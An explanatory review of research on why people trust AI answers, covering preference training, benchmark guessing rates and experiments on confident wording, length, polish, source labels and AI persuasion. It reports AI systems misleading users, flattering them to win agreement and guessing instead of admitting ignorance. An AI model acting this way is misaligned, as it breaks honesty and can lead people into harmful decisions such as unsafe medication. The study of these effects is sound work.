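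That result is now in some doubt. In 2025 Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reviewed the code and reported serious bugs, which they thought had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for the model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect in commercial chatbots. The reviewers did not dispute the general argument that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead.

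Liang and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that preference training made models more indifferent to truth, which included using true statements to give a misleading impression. The same training can also make models agreeable. Sharma and colleagues found that raters tend to favour answers that match a user's stated views, and that both people and reward models sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

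Ibrahim and colleagues add that models imitate experts by using citations, structured responses and assertive phrasing, and that they present invented facts the same way as real ones. Models would write in much of this style even without preference training, since the text they first learn from includes plenty of writing by confident experts. Training on raters' preferences encourages them to use it more often than the evidence justifies.

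### How often leading models guess

Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers and compare them on standard tests, where a persuasive tone doesn't raise the score. The scoring can still encourage guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or no answer, so a model with a 25% chance of being right gains a quarter of a point on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues and Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, both argued that this gives models and their developers an incentive to attempt every question.

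If a wrong answer costs a point, the same guess loses half a point on average, and guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall that scores models in this way. It covers business, law, health, software and other fields. The company also reports a "hallucination rate":

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

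The rate counts only the questions the model did not answer correctly. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

In autumn 2026 the rate varied widely among the leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (28 October 2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

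The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. For some of these models, subtracting the published net score from the published accuracy gives roughly how often the model was wrong across the whole test. Figures calculated this way are marked "about" in the table.

| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |
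| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65% | about 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | about 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | about 2% | 4% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly, but it also guessed on more than half of the rest. Leaving partial answers aside, about 13% of its answers were wrong, compared with about 7% of Gemini 4 Carbon's. Someone settling a pub argument might still prefer Fable because it was right far more often, while the man with the blood thinner might do better with a model that more often answers "I don't know."

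Google's low rates show that a leading model doesn't have to guess when it lacks the answer, but they seem to be recent. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported rates of 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on an older version of the test. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but Google's fall from 50% to 4% is probably too large for that change to explain. Anthropic's rate appears to have risen over the same months, so guessing was not falling steadily across the field.

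The rate can vary even within one model. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, where effort is how much computation the model uses for reasoning before it answers. A low rate also doesn't prove that a model is good. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, scored 8%, and a model that declined every question would score zero.

The guessing rate measures only whether a model answers. A wrong answer counts the same whether the model states it flatly or adds that it may be mistaken, though a reader could well treat the two differently.

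## Does wording alone raise trust?

People believe the same AI answer more or less depending on how it is worded. There is good evidence that they believe it more when it includes "I am sure" rather than "I am not sure", and fairly good evidence that length affects belief. The evidence for polish is weaker, because an AI system that polishes a text usually changes its content too. There is little evidence that warmth has an effect.

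### The same answer with different explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with an AI's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. The models, now old, were GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which answered multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as physics and history, and GPT-4o, which answered trivia questions. The researchers chose hard questions so that most participants would have to rely on the explanation.

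They compared people's estimates with the model's own confidence, a probability that researchers can extract but users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. For trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

They then scored both sets of probabilities in two ways. Calibration error measures how far confidence is from accuracy. If people put 90% on a group of answers and only 60% of them are right, the error for that group is 30 points. The overall score averages these errors:

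calibration error = average of |confidence − accuracy| over groups of answers, weighted by group size

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. The calibration gap and the discrimination gap are the differences between people's scores and the model's on each measure.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
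|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Calibration error: people, ordinary explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| Calibration error: people, wording matched to the model's confidence | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| Discrimination: model | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| Discrimination: people, ordinary explanations | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Discrimination: people, wording matched to the model's confidence | 69% | 65% | 69% |

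With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the model's own confidence separated them fairly well. The calibration gap was large for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, mainly because people believed too many of the answers. For GPT-4o it was only about 2 points.

The choice of questions probably made people look more overconfident than they are in everyday use. The researchers deliberately included many questions for which model uncertainty was high, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. GPT-4o got 85% right on the larger set of trivia questions they sampled from. Someone who reasonably expected it to be right 85% of the time would still have scored badly.

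In the second experiment, 179 of the participants saw responses that varied in certainty and length while the AI's chosen answer stayed the same. Each response began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Without an explanation, participants saw only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

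People's confidence rose with each step up in certainty and in length, and the statistical evidence for both was strong. The extra length did not help them judge. Their discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare sentence, a difference that could easily be chance. If this carries over to medical questions, several paragraphs about ibuprofen would have convinced the man with the blood thinner more than a one-line reply, without making it easier for him to see that the advice was wrong.

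The experiment did not completely separate certainty from content. To get hesitant explanations, the researchers asked the model to explain why it was unsure, and it sometimes produced real objections. One hesitant reply to a physics question ended by recommending a different option. In a further experiment with 81 people, the researchers had the model reword its original explanation to sound more or less sure, which kept more of the reasoning the same. The results were similar.

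Believing a confident statement is often reasonable. A pharmacist who says "I'm sure" usually is, because most pharmacists would say so if they weren't. The models' ordinary explanations gave people much less information about how confident the model was. Steyvers and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence, using only the ratings where the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" when the model's confidence was up to 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that.

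Both gaps narrowed, as the table shows, and for GPT-4o people's calibration error fell below the model's own. But this was a simulation on existing ratings, and nobody used a system that consistently worded its answers this way. The researchers also picked the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which overstates how well the method works. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, people's calibration error was 20.3 and their discrimination was 65%, still better than with ordinary explanations.

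Better-matched wording did not lead people to more correct answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer, which was the same as the AI's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if there is another way to find the right one. Participants had no other way in the experiment, but outside it, someone with a question about a prescription can call a pharmacist.

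### Confident phrasing in four languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested how the certainty an AI expresses affects people's reliance on it when they see almost none of its answer. For each of French, German and Japanese, they recruited 45 speakers who also spoke English. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of an AI reply, such as "I think it's...", then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. Hedged openings made people less willing to rely on the reply. People relied on plain openings, such as "The answer is...", even more than on emphatic ones, so a model can win people's trust without insisting that it is certain.

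The researchers combined these choices with the models' error rates to estimate the danger from confident phrasing:

overreliance risk = how often people rely on confident phrasing × how often confidently phrased answers are wrong

Participants relied on confident English openings 66.34% of the time. In a separate test on exam questions, 11.26% of GPT-4o's confidently phrased English answers were wrong:

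66.34% × 11.26% = 7.47%

On this estimate, people would rely on a wrong answer about seven times in every 100 confidently phrased answers. For Japanese the figure was 78.91% × 14.85%, or 11.72%. GPT-4o hedged much more often in Japanese, but the same bilingual people gave Japanese hedges less weight than English ones, so the extra hedging protected them less than its frequency would suggest.

Multiplying the two rates assumes that people would rely on wrong confident answers as often as on right ones. Participants in the experiment never saw the answers, so they couldn't spot the wrong ones. In ordinary use, someone might recognise a mistake and reject it. The two rates also come from different sets of questions, and the researchers had told the models to include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt, which chatbots seldom do unprompted.

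The estimate also leaves out how often a model uses confident phrasing. GPT-4o used it in 42% of its English answers, so 7.47% of confident answers is about 3% of all its answers. That 3% doesn't include the wrong hedged answers that people would also rely on. The estimate is useful for comparing languages or models under the same test, but it doesn't measure how often chatbots mislead their users.

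### Is detail style or content?

A long explanation usually gives more reasons than a short one, so the effect of length on trust may come entirely from the added reasons rather than the wording. Research on political persuasion suggests that much of an AI system's influence comes from the number of facts it offers.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the views of nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. They gave the models different persuasion strategies at random. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for telling it simply to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to recast the argument to fit the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction.

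Across the strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its plausible range was 0.05 to 0.99 because there were so few strategies to compare. The researchers also randomised the strategies rather than the number of claims, so something else about the fact-heavy conversations could have made them persuasive.

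*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later set of experiments, compared AI with debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' 54. Even after coaching, the debaters moved opinion by 4.1 points less than the AI. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to about 51 words a reply and made it wait about a minute and a half before answering.

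The limit on the AI made its replies slower and shorter and left room for fewer facts, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these mattered. The coaching led debaters to make about 1.6 more factual claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance. At 0.3 points per claim, 1.6 claims should add about half a point, which is too little for an experiment of this size to detect, so the coaching result doesn't count against the idea that facts persuade.

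These findings also don't show that people weigh the facts they hear. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and few participants could have checked much in that time. In 1984 the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo found that students with little stake in a proposal were more persuaded by a longer list of arguments, even when the arguments were weak. Students who would be affected by the proposal paid more attention to the quality of the arguments.

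The same detail can work as content for one reader and as style for another. A pharmacist can check an account of how ibuprofen and a blood thinner act in the body, while a patient learns mainly that the reply is detailed. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, detail seems to have worked mostly as style, since longer explanations raised confidence without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

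A cleaner test would vary the number of words while keeping the number of claims the same, or replace useful facts with irrelevant ones while keeping the length the same. None of these experiments did either, so they support only the conclusion that longer, more detailed answers are more convincing, without establishing why.

### Does polish matter?

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) studied what happens to a text when AI systems pass it along repeatedly, as in the game of telephone. At each of 100 steps, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash received the previous message and was told to share the important parts. A last step rewrote the result for a human reader. About 200 people then read either the original texts or the rewritten ones. Two of the texts were about artificial sweeteners, one full of hedges and one very assertive, and readers rated them from 1 to 7.

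| | Hedged: original | Hedged: rewritten | Assertive: original | Assertive: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Trust it | 3.56 | 4.30 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
| Would use sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Would share the text | 3.19 | 4.20 | 3.10 | 3.65 |

Readers found the rewritten versions more credible and trusted them more, but they were no more willing to use sweeteners. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that AI rewriting may make a text sound authoritative without making it proportionally more persuasive about what to do. However, readers were more willing to share the rewritten texts, and whether someone uses sweeteners depends on taste and health as well as on one short text. For both sharing and using sweeteners, the researchers asked about intentions and did not observe what readers later did.

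The rewriting moved every text towards a moderately confident tone, making hedged texts more assertive and assertive ones less so. Readers trusted the rewritten versions of both more, so more certainty doesn't always bring more trust. "I am sure that the answer is velocity" sounds competent, but the phrase "mathematical fact", used for conclusions in some of the assertive originals, may have put readers off.

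The same process changed the content as well as the wording. It cut a news article from 195 words to about 50 and removed two-thirds of the details the researchers were tracking. People who read the short version rated it less informative and answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for people who read the original. Rewriting also did not always raise trust. Readers found rewritten versions of emotional posts about leaving a job clearly less genuine than the originals.

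Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied more ordinary writing in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In the main study, 1,501 people each wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on political questions. An AI then wrote a version from the person's rating, notes or full paragraph, which the person could edit. Readers who did not know about the AI rated its versions 9.5 points clearer than the people's own paragraphs on a 100-point scale, and rated the writers 7.8 points more confident.

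Further experiments measured what readers did. In a game with real money, 802 people decided how much of 20 pence to entrust to the writer of a paragraph. They entrusted about 1.6 pence more to writers who had used AI. Among nearly 8,000 other readers, the AI versions shifted opinion 1.4 points further than the human ones. Both effects were largest where the AI had most changed readers' impressions, and there was no detectable effect on persuasion where it had changed them little.

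This is strong evidence that AI help can win a writer trust, and the money makes it more convincing than ratings alone. It is weaker evidence about wording, because an AI that received only a number from 0 to 100 had to supply every reason itself. The largest change, 23.4 points, was in how informative the paragraphs seemed. Readers' impressions changed by an average of 10.5 points when the AI had only the number, and by 4.8 points when it had the writer's whole paragraph to rewrite. The smaller figure is probably closer to the effect of polished wording.

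AI-assisted writers also came across as friendlier, but their friendliness changed along with everything else. An experiment on advice about personal conflicts varied warmth separately and found that a warmer tone had no effect.

The 81-person experiment by Zhang and colleagues did not vary how polished the summaries were, and is only weak evidence that readers can't tell fluent fabrications from accurate summaries. Each participant rated only one summary without any added signal. The fabricated ones were about silk or matcha and the accurate one was about quantum computing, so the topic could have affected the ratings. A rough calculation from the published effect size gives a plausible range from 1.6 points in favour of the fabrications to 0.6 in favour of the accurate one, on a scale from 0 to 10. The experiment may therefore have missed a slight ability to tell them apart, but probably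 not a large one.

Some participants said they had relied on how the text was written, including one who judged accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed." When a panel beside the text showed how many of its claims had support, people rated accurate summaries 8.08 and fabricated ones 3.93. But the researchers had set the panel to be right every time. When they tested the automatic scoring that a real panel would use, it was barely better than chance at identifying false answers.

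*AI polish makes it harder to spot problems* describes a more direct test by the software company Atlassian. The company asked 903 office workers to review either a rough or an AI-polished version of a draft proposal with two deliberate flaws. Reviewers of the polished version were 22% less likely to mention one flaw and 15% less likely to mention the other. They also read more slowly, so ease of reading is an unlikely explanation. Adding an "Early Draft" label and a request for feedback almost removed the effect, which suggests that some reviewers had held back because the work looked finished, not because they believed it more. Atlassian reports no margins of error, so the result deserves only modest weight.

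Data from real conversations show a similar pattern but can't establish the cause. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with its chatbot, Claude, during one week in January. When a conversation produced an artifact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code, users were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7 points) or question Claude's reasoning (3.1 points).

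Users may have asked fewer questions because the work looked complete. But the comparison covers different kinds of task rather than polished and rough versions of the same work. Anthropic notes that factual precision may matter less in designing an app's screen than in a legal analysis, and that people may check code by running it, which the conversation wouldn't show. Users who made artifacts were also 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal, so they were paying attention. The gaps are small enough that any of these differences could explain them.

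## Do people trust AI more than human sources?

Whether people trust AI more than human sources depends on what researchers compare. When people don't know who wrote an answer, they rate AI answers about as highly as human ones, and sometimes higher. When researchers show people the same text under different labels, an AI label often lowers the ratings. But people who discuss a question with an adviser before deciding have followed AI advisers more often than untrained human ones. These findings are compatible because people can judge an unlabelled answer only by its text, changing the label measures only the effect of the named source, and a discussion also depends on the adviser's knowledge and effort.

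### Unlabelled text

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) took 150 medical questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer the public, and used GPT-3, an early language model, to write a second answer to each. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. The researchers used these judgments to class 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. They then ran three experiments with about 100 people each. Every participant read ten questions with one answer each, drawn from 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers.

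In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for high-accuracy AI answers and 50% for low-accuracy ones, about the rate expected by chance. They were about as confident in their wrong guesses as in their right ones.

In the second experiment, other participants rated the answers without any information about the source. All the ratings except validity are out of 5.

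| | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understood the answer | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

High-accuracy AI answers scored significantly higher than doctors' answers on every measure except willingness to follow the advice. Low-accuracy AI answers were significantly easier to understand than doctors' answers and scored about the same on the other measures.

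"Low accuracy" did not always mean wrong, since the group included answers that one physician marked yes and three marked maybe. When other physicians later rated the full set of answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's and the doctors', so it may have been reasonable to trust the two sources equally overall. Worryingly, though, participants trusted the answers physicians doubted nearly as much as the answers physicians approved.

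The doctors were also easier to match than they would have been in a clinic. They wrote short forum replies, some with misspellings and missing words, and could not ask the patient anything first. But GPT-3 is much weaker than current models. Participants only imagined being the patient, so we know only how willing they said they were to follow the advice.

Wording may not explain the ratings. Shekar and colleagues used software to compare the answers and found no significant differences in length, emotional tone or reading ease. Answers averaged 40 to 47 words in every group, so the effect of long explanations on confidence can't account for the result. Yet participants found the AI answers easier to understand. The reading-ease formula measures only word and sentence length, so it would miss a misspelling or a muddled order of points. The AI answers may have been more articulate in ways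 the software didn't measure, or they may have answered the questions better.

AI text does not always have this advantage. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had 214 people rate real posts from before 2020 and AI-revised versions. On average, the revision had no detectable effect on how trustworthy the posts seemed, and readers identified the revised posts no better than chance. But the instructions to the AI mattered, and ratings rose most when the researchers asked it to add an idea missing from the original. Readers had no way of knowing that the idea was not the supposed author's.

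Expertise in the subject doesn't seem to help people recognise AI text either. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers with a background in machine learning could tell if summaries of research papers were human-written, AI-written or human-written with AI edits. They were right on 35 of 98 attempts (36%), when guessing would give 33%. They recognised only 3 of the 33 summaries that AI had written in full.

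### The same text under an AI label

People often find work less appealing when it is labelled as AI-made. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews several experiments in which people rated identical work differently depending on its supposed origin. In one, 565 people liked the same paintings less and found them less beautiful when the label said AI had made them. In another, readers preferred news articles labelled as human-written to identical ones labelled as computer-written, although readers had rated the computer-written articles as more credible when they didn't know the source.

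Merely suspecting that AI helped write a text can have a similar effect. Jakesch and colleagues (2019) showed participants Airbnb host profiles, all written by people, and led them to believe that AI had helped write some. Participants trusted the hosts of those profiles less.

Some of this research measures trust in people who use AI rather than trust in AI itself. Across 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, Schilke and Reimann found that people and organisations were trusted less when they disclosed using AI. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) calls this a "transparency penalty", since trust in the author falls even when the text is just as good. A patient might think less of a pharmacist for having a chatbot write a leaflet, because it seems careless, but still believe what the leaflet says about ibuprofen.

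AI labels have a less consistent effect on belief in the text itself. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a nationally representative sample of UK adults rated the same content as less accurate when it carried an AI label, but the label had limited effects beyond that. Li and Yang (2024) labelled both human-written content and AI-generated misinformation as AI-generated and found no significant effect on credibility. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used a flattering AI system, and some of them saw a notice that it was AI. The notice did not significantly change any of their ratings of the system, probably because people who are already talking to a chatbot learn little from being told it is AI.

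The medical experiments also gave mixed results. In the third, Shekar and colleagues randomly labeled the answers as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. Participants trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them. The doctor label did not significantly raise trust in the low-accuracy answers, and labels had little effect on the other ratings.

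Physicians may be more sensitive to the source. Those who knew which answers came from AI rated them less accurate, weaker and less complete than the doctors' answers, while those who didn't know found no significant difference. But different physicians did the two sets of ratings, so they may also have had different standards for a good answer.

In the experiment on research summaries, Akpinar and colleagues told about half of their 69 readers how each summary had been written and asked the rest to guess. They estimated average trust on a scale from −2 to 2:

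| | Readers who guessed | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Human-written, AI-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| AI-written | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure made trust positive even for AI-written summaries. But trust in those summaries hardly changed. One of the two scores was statistically significant and the other wasn't, which doesn't show that they differ from each other. Disclosure seems to have raised trust mainly in the human-written summaries. That would fit the usual preference for human work, though with so few readers the whole pattern could be chance. Asking people to guess may also have made them suspicious of everything they read.

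### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Research on whether people follow computers or other people is older than chatbots. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people make forecasts and let some of them watch a statistical model do the same. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when it had outperformed the human forecaster. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation. Participants changed their numerical estimates more when they thought the advice came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from people.

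The results may differ largely because the experiments were designed differently. People in the first set lost faith in the model after seeing it fail, while people in the second mostly had no record of mistakes to judge. The computer gave no written argument for its answer in either set, so the results reflect trust in its reputation.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) ran a similar test in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. They asked 410 Americans 40 questions each, such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people, then showed them an answer labelled "ChatGPT's choice" and let them change their own. The labelled answers came from earlier participants and were correct about 62% of the time, as often as the answers of the people receiving them. When the labelled answer differed from their own, participants switched 58% of the time, even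 though it came with no explanation.

Switching barely improved participants' accuracy, which went from 62.7% to 63.1%, as one would expect when two equally accurate sources disagree on a question with two possible answers. Participants also didn't become more cautious, switching 57% of the time in the first half of the task and 60% in the second. The experiment shows that a bare answer under ChatGPT's name can influence people considerably, but it had no comparison group that saw the same advice under a person's name.

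Participants who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent, meaning better able to reason, remember and plan, followed its advice more often, while those who rated it as more capable of feelings such as happiness followed it slightly less. Articulate answers might make a chatbot seem intelligent and so increase reliance on it, but this experiment couldn't test that because the advice had no wording to vary. The ratings also can't show cause and effect, since people who generally like AI may both think it intelligent and follow its advice.

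### Does experience teach people when to ignore AI?

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments in which people discussed questions with advisers who had different track records. In the first experiment, the chatbot was right in all of the first four conversations for one group of students, in two for another, and in none for the group described earlier. The second experiment used the same procedure but never showed students the correct answers.

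In the third experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answers or not, and assigned some to read a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. In the first two experiments, the last question had been one of those the students were least certain about. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

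The table shows how often students adopted the adviser's answer to the last question. The adviser disagreed with them every time.

| | Right four times | Right twice | Wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: conversation, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: conversation, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: conversation, with feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: conversation, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
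| Experiment 3: hint, with feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
| Experiment 3: hint, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |

The high rates in the first two experiments partly reflect how unsure the students were. The researchers estimated how often a student would switch by chance:

chance of switching = (1 − confidence) ÷ 2

By this measure, someone with no confidence would switch half the time, and someone who was certain would never switch. The average was 40% in the first experiment and about 3% in the third, which makes the third experiment's figures more striking. Those figures also measure strict overreliance, because every student began with the right answer and was then given a wrong suggestion.

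Students learned to discount a bad adviser only when they saw the correct answers. Without that feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong all four times persuaded 48% of students to give up a right answer, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. That gap could easily be due to chance, so the chatbot's record made no detectable difference to how persuasive it was.

Feedback confirming that an adviser is reliable leads people to follow it more, including when it is wrong. Students who had seen the chatbot proved right four times gave up their own correct answer 67% of the time when it then made a mistake, compared with 38% among students who saw no feedback.

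Students without feedback noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, they gave in to the accurate chatbot 83% of the time when it disagreed with them and to the inaccurate one 53% of the time. But they didn't carry this doubt over to the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that a student could be sure enough to keep an answer but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

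Everyday use of a chatbot is often more like the condition without feedback. The man with the blood thinner might take ibuprofen for three days, have no bleeding and conclude the advice was good, when he had only been lucky. If he did bleed, he might blame the blood thinner alone.

Conversation with the chatbot was more persuasive than a hint across the third experiment (42% against 17%), but this can't show that articulate wording made the difference, because the two also differed in other ways. The chatbot gave reasons and answered objections, while the hint contained only an answer. The instructions also described the hint as coming from "an experimental AI assistant" but called the chatbot "an advisor", so students may have discounted the hint because of its label.

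Being sure of an answer gave people some protection against false claims. Across all four experiments, the researchers estimated that people who were 50% confident were about as easy to talk into a wrong answer as into a right one. When people were 90% confident, AI advisers succeeded about 17 percentage points less often with false claims than with true ones. But 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so confidence was a poor guide to who needed protecting. Students high in need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, also resisted more, while those who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability did not.

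### People against AI as advisers

In the fourth experiment, 263 American adults made decisions with the help of an adviser. Some talked to OpenAI's GPT-5 and the others to fellow participants, and all of them saw the correct answer after each conversation. Across all the conversations, they ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time.

These totals include many conversations in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start, so that keeping the same answer counted as a success. On the last question, where the adviser always disagreed, the AI changed people's answers about 71% of the time and human advisers about 48%. The results also depended on who was right:

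| Last question | AI adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser right, participant wrong: participant switched | 78% | 65% |
| Adviser wrong, participant right: participant switched | 63% | 33% |

The AI's lead over human sources was larger when it was wrong, although that increase could be due to chance. People gave up a correct answer nearly twice as often for the AI as for a person.

A better record made people more likely to follow an AI adviser but had no significant effect for human advisers. On the last question, people followed the AI 90% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations and 55% of the time if it had been right in two. They followed human advisers with the same records 51% and 45% of the time. The AI's lead over human advisers was therefore much smaller when both had mixed records.

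The experiment suggests that what the adviser wrote mattered more than whether people believed it was an AI, so it doesn't show that people simply prefer AI as a source. The instructions called both kinds of adviser "an advisor" without saying which it was. In a survey at the end, 94% of those who had talked to the AI recognised it, but 53% of those who had talked to a person also thought they had been talking to an AI. Among those who had talked to a person, the ones who thought it was an AI followed the advice about as often as the ones who thought it was human.

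The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' (a median of 237 characters versus 56), and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. The human advisers had no special knowledge of the questions and had to argue against their own first answer about half the time. Even when defending a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One argued that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. They also abandoned their assigned position in 6% of conversations, which the AI never did. In this experiment, a well-informed AI had more influence than strangers arguing about physics and probability, but a physics teacher might have done much better than those strangers.

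Jones and colleagues also found that, across all the conversations where an AI disagreed with the participant, flattery was the tactic that most clearly predicted success. When the AI's first message included flattery, the odds of success were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for how the participant had begun. That is equivalent to a chance of about 85% instead of 70%. But the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, and an AI may flatter people who already sound receptive. Flattery also probably explains little of GPT-5's lead over people, because GPT-5 used it in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

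### AI against expert persuaders

The 2026 persuasion experiments described earlier, which compared AI with champion debaters, used stronger human opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues had either an AI or a person try to change participants' minds about British policy questions by text, without telling participants which it was. The table shows how far opinions shifted on a 100-point scale, compared with those of people who had chatted about something else.

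| Human persuaders | Shift caused by these people | AI's extra shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The most persuasive tenth of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI's advantage therefore holds against skilled, prepared people competing for cash prizes. Another experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus people gave to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers by about 7. Everyone had to type, so the canvassers might have done better in person.

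These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. The researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

A more confident tone does not explain the AI's advantage. The AI used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges than the human persuaders, and controlling for both did not reduce its lead. As in the 2025 persuasion experiments, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion much better than tone did. People were also poor at spotting false claims. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to how much of the persuader's information was false.

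### How people can rate AI lower and still follow it more

An AI label can lower people's trust in a given text while AI advice remains more influential, because chatbots and humans seldom give the same advice in the same words. The man with the blood thinner might believe a paragraph slightly less if he knew that a chatbot had written it. But if a neighbour told him "I think it's fine" and a chatbot gave him four paragraphs on how the two drugs interact, he could still find the chatbot more convincing.

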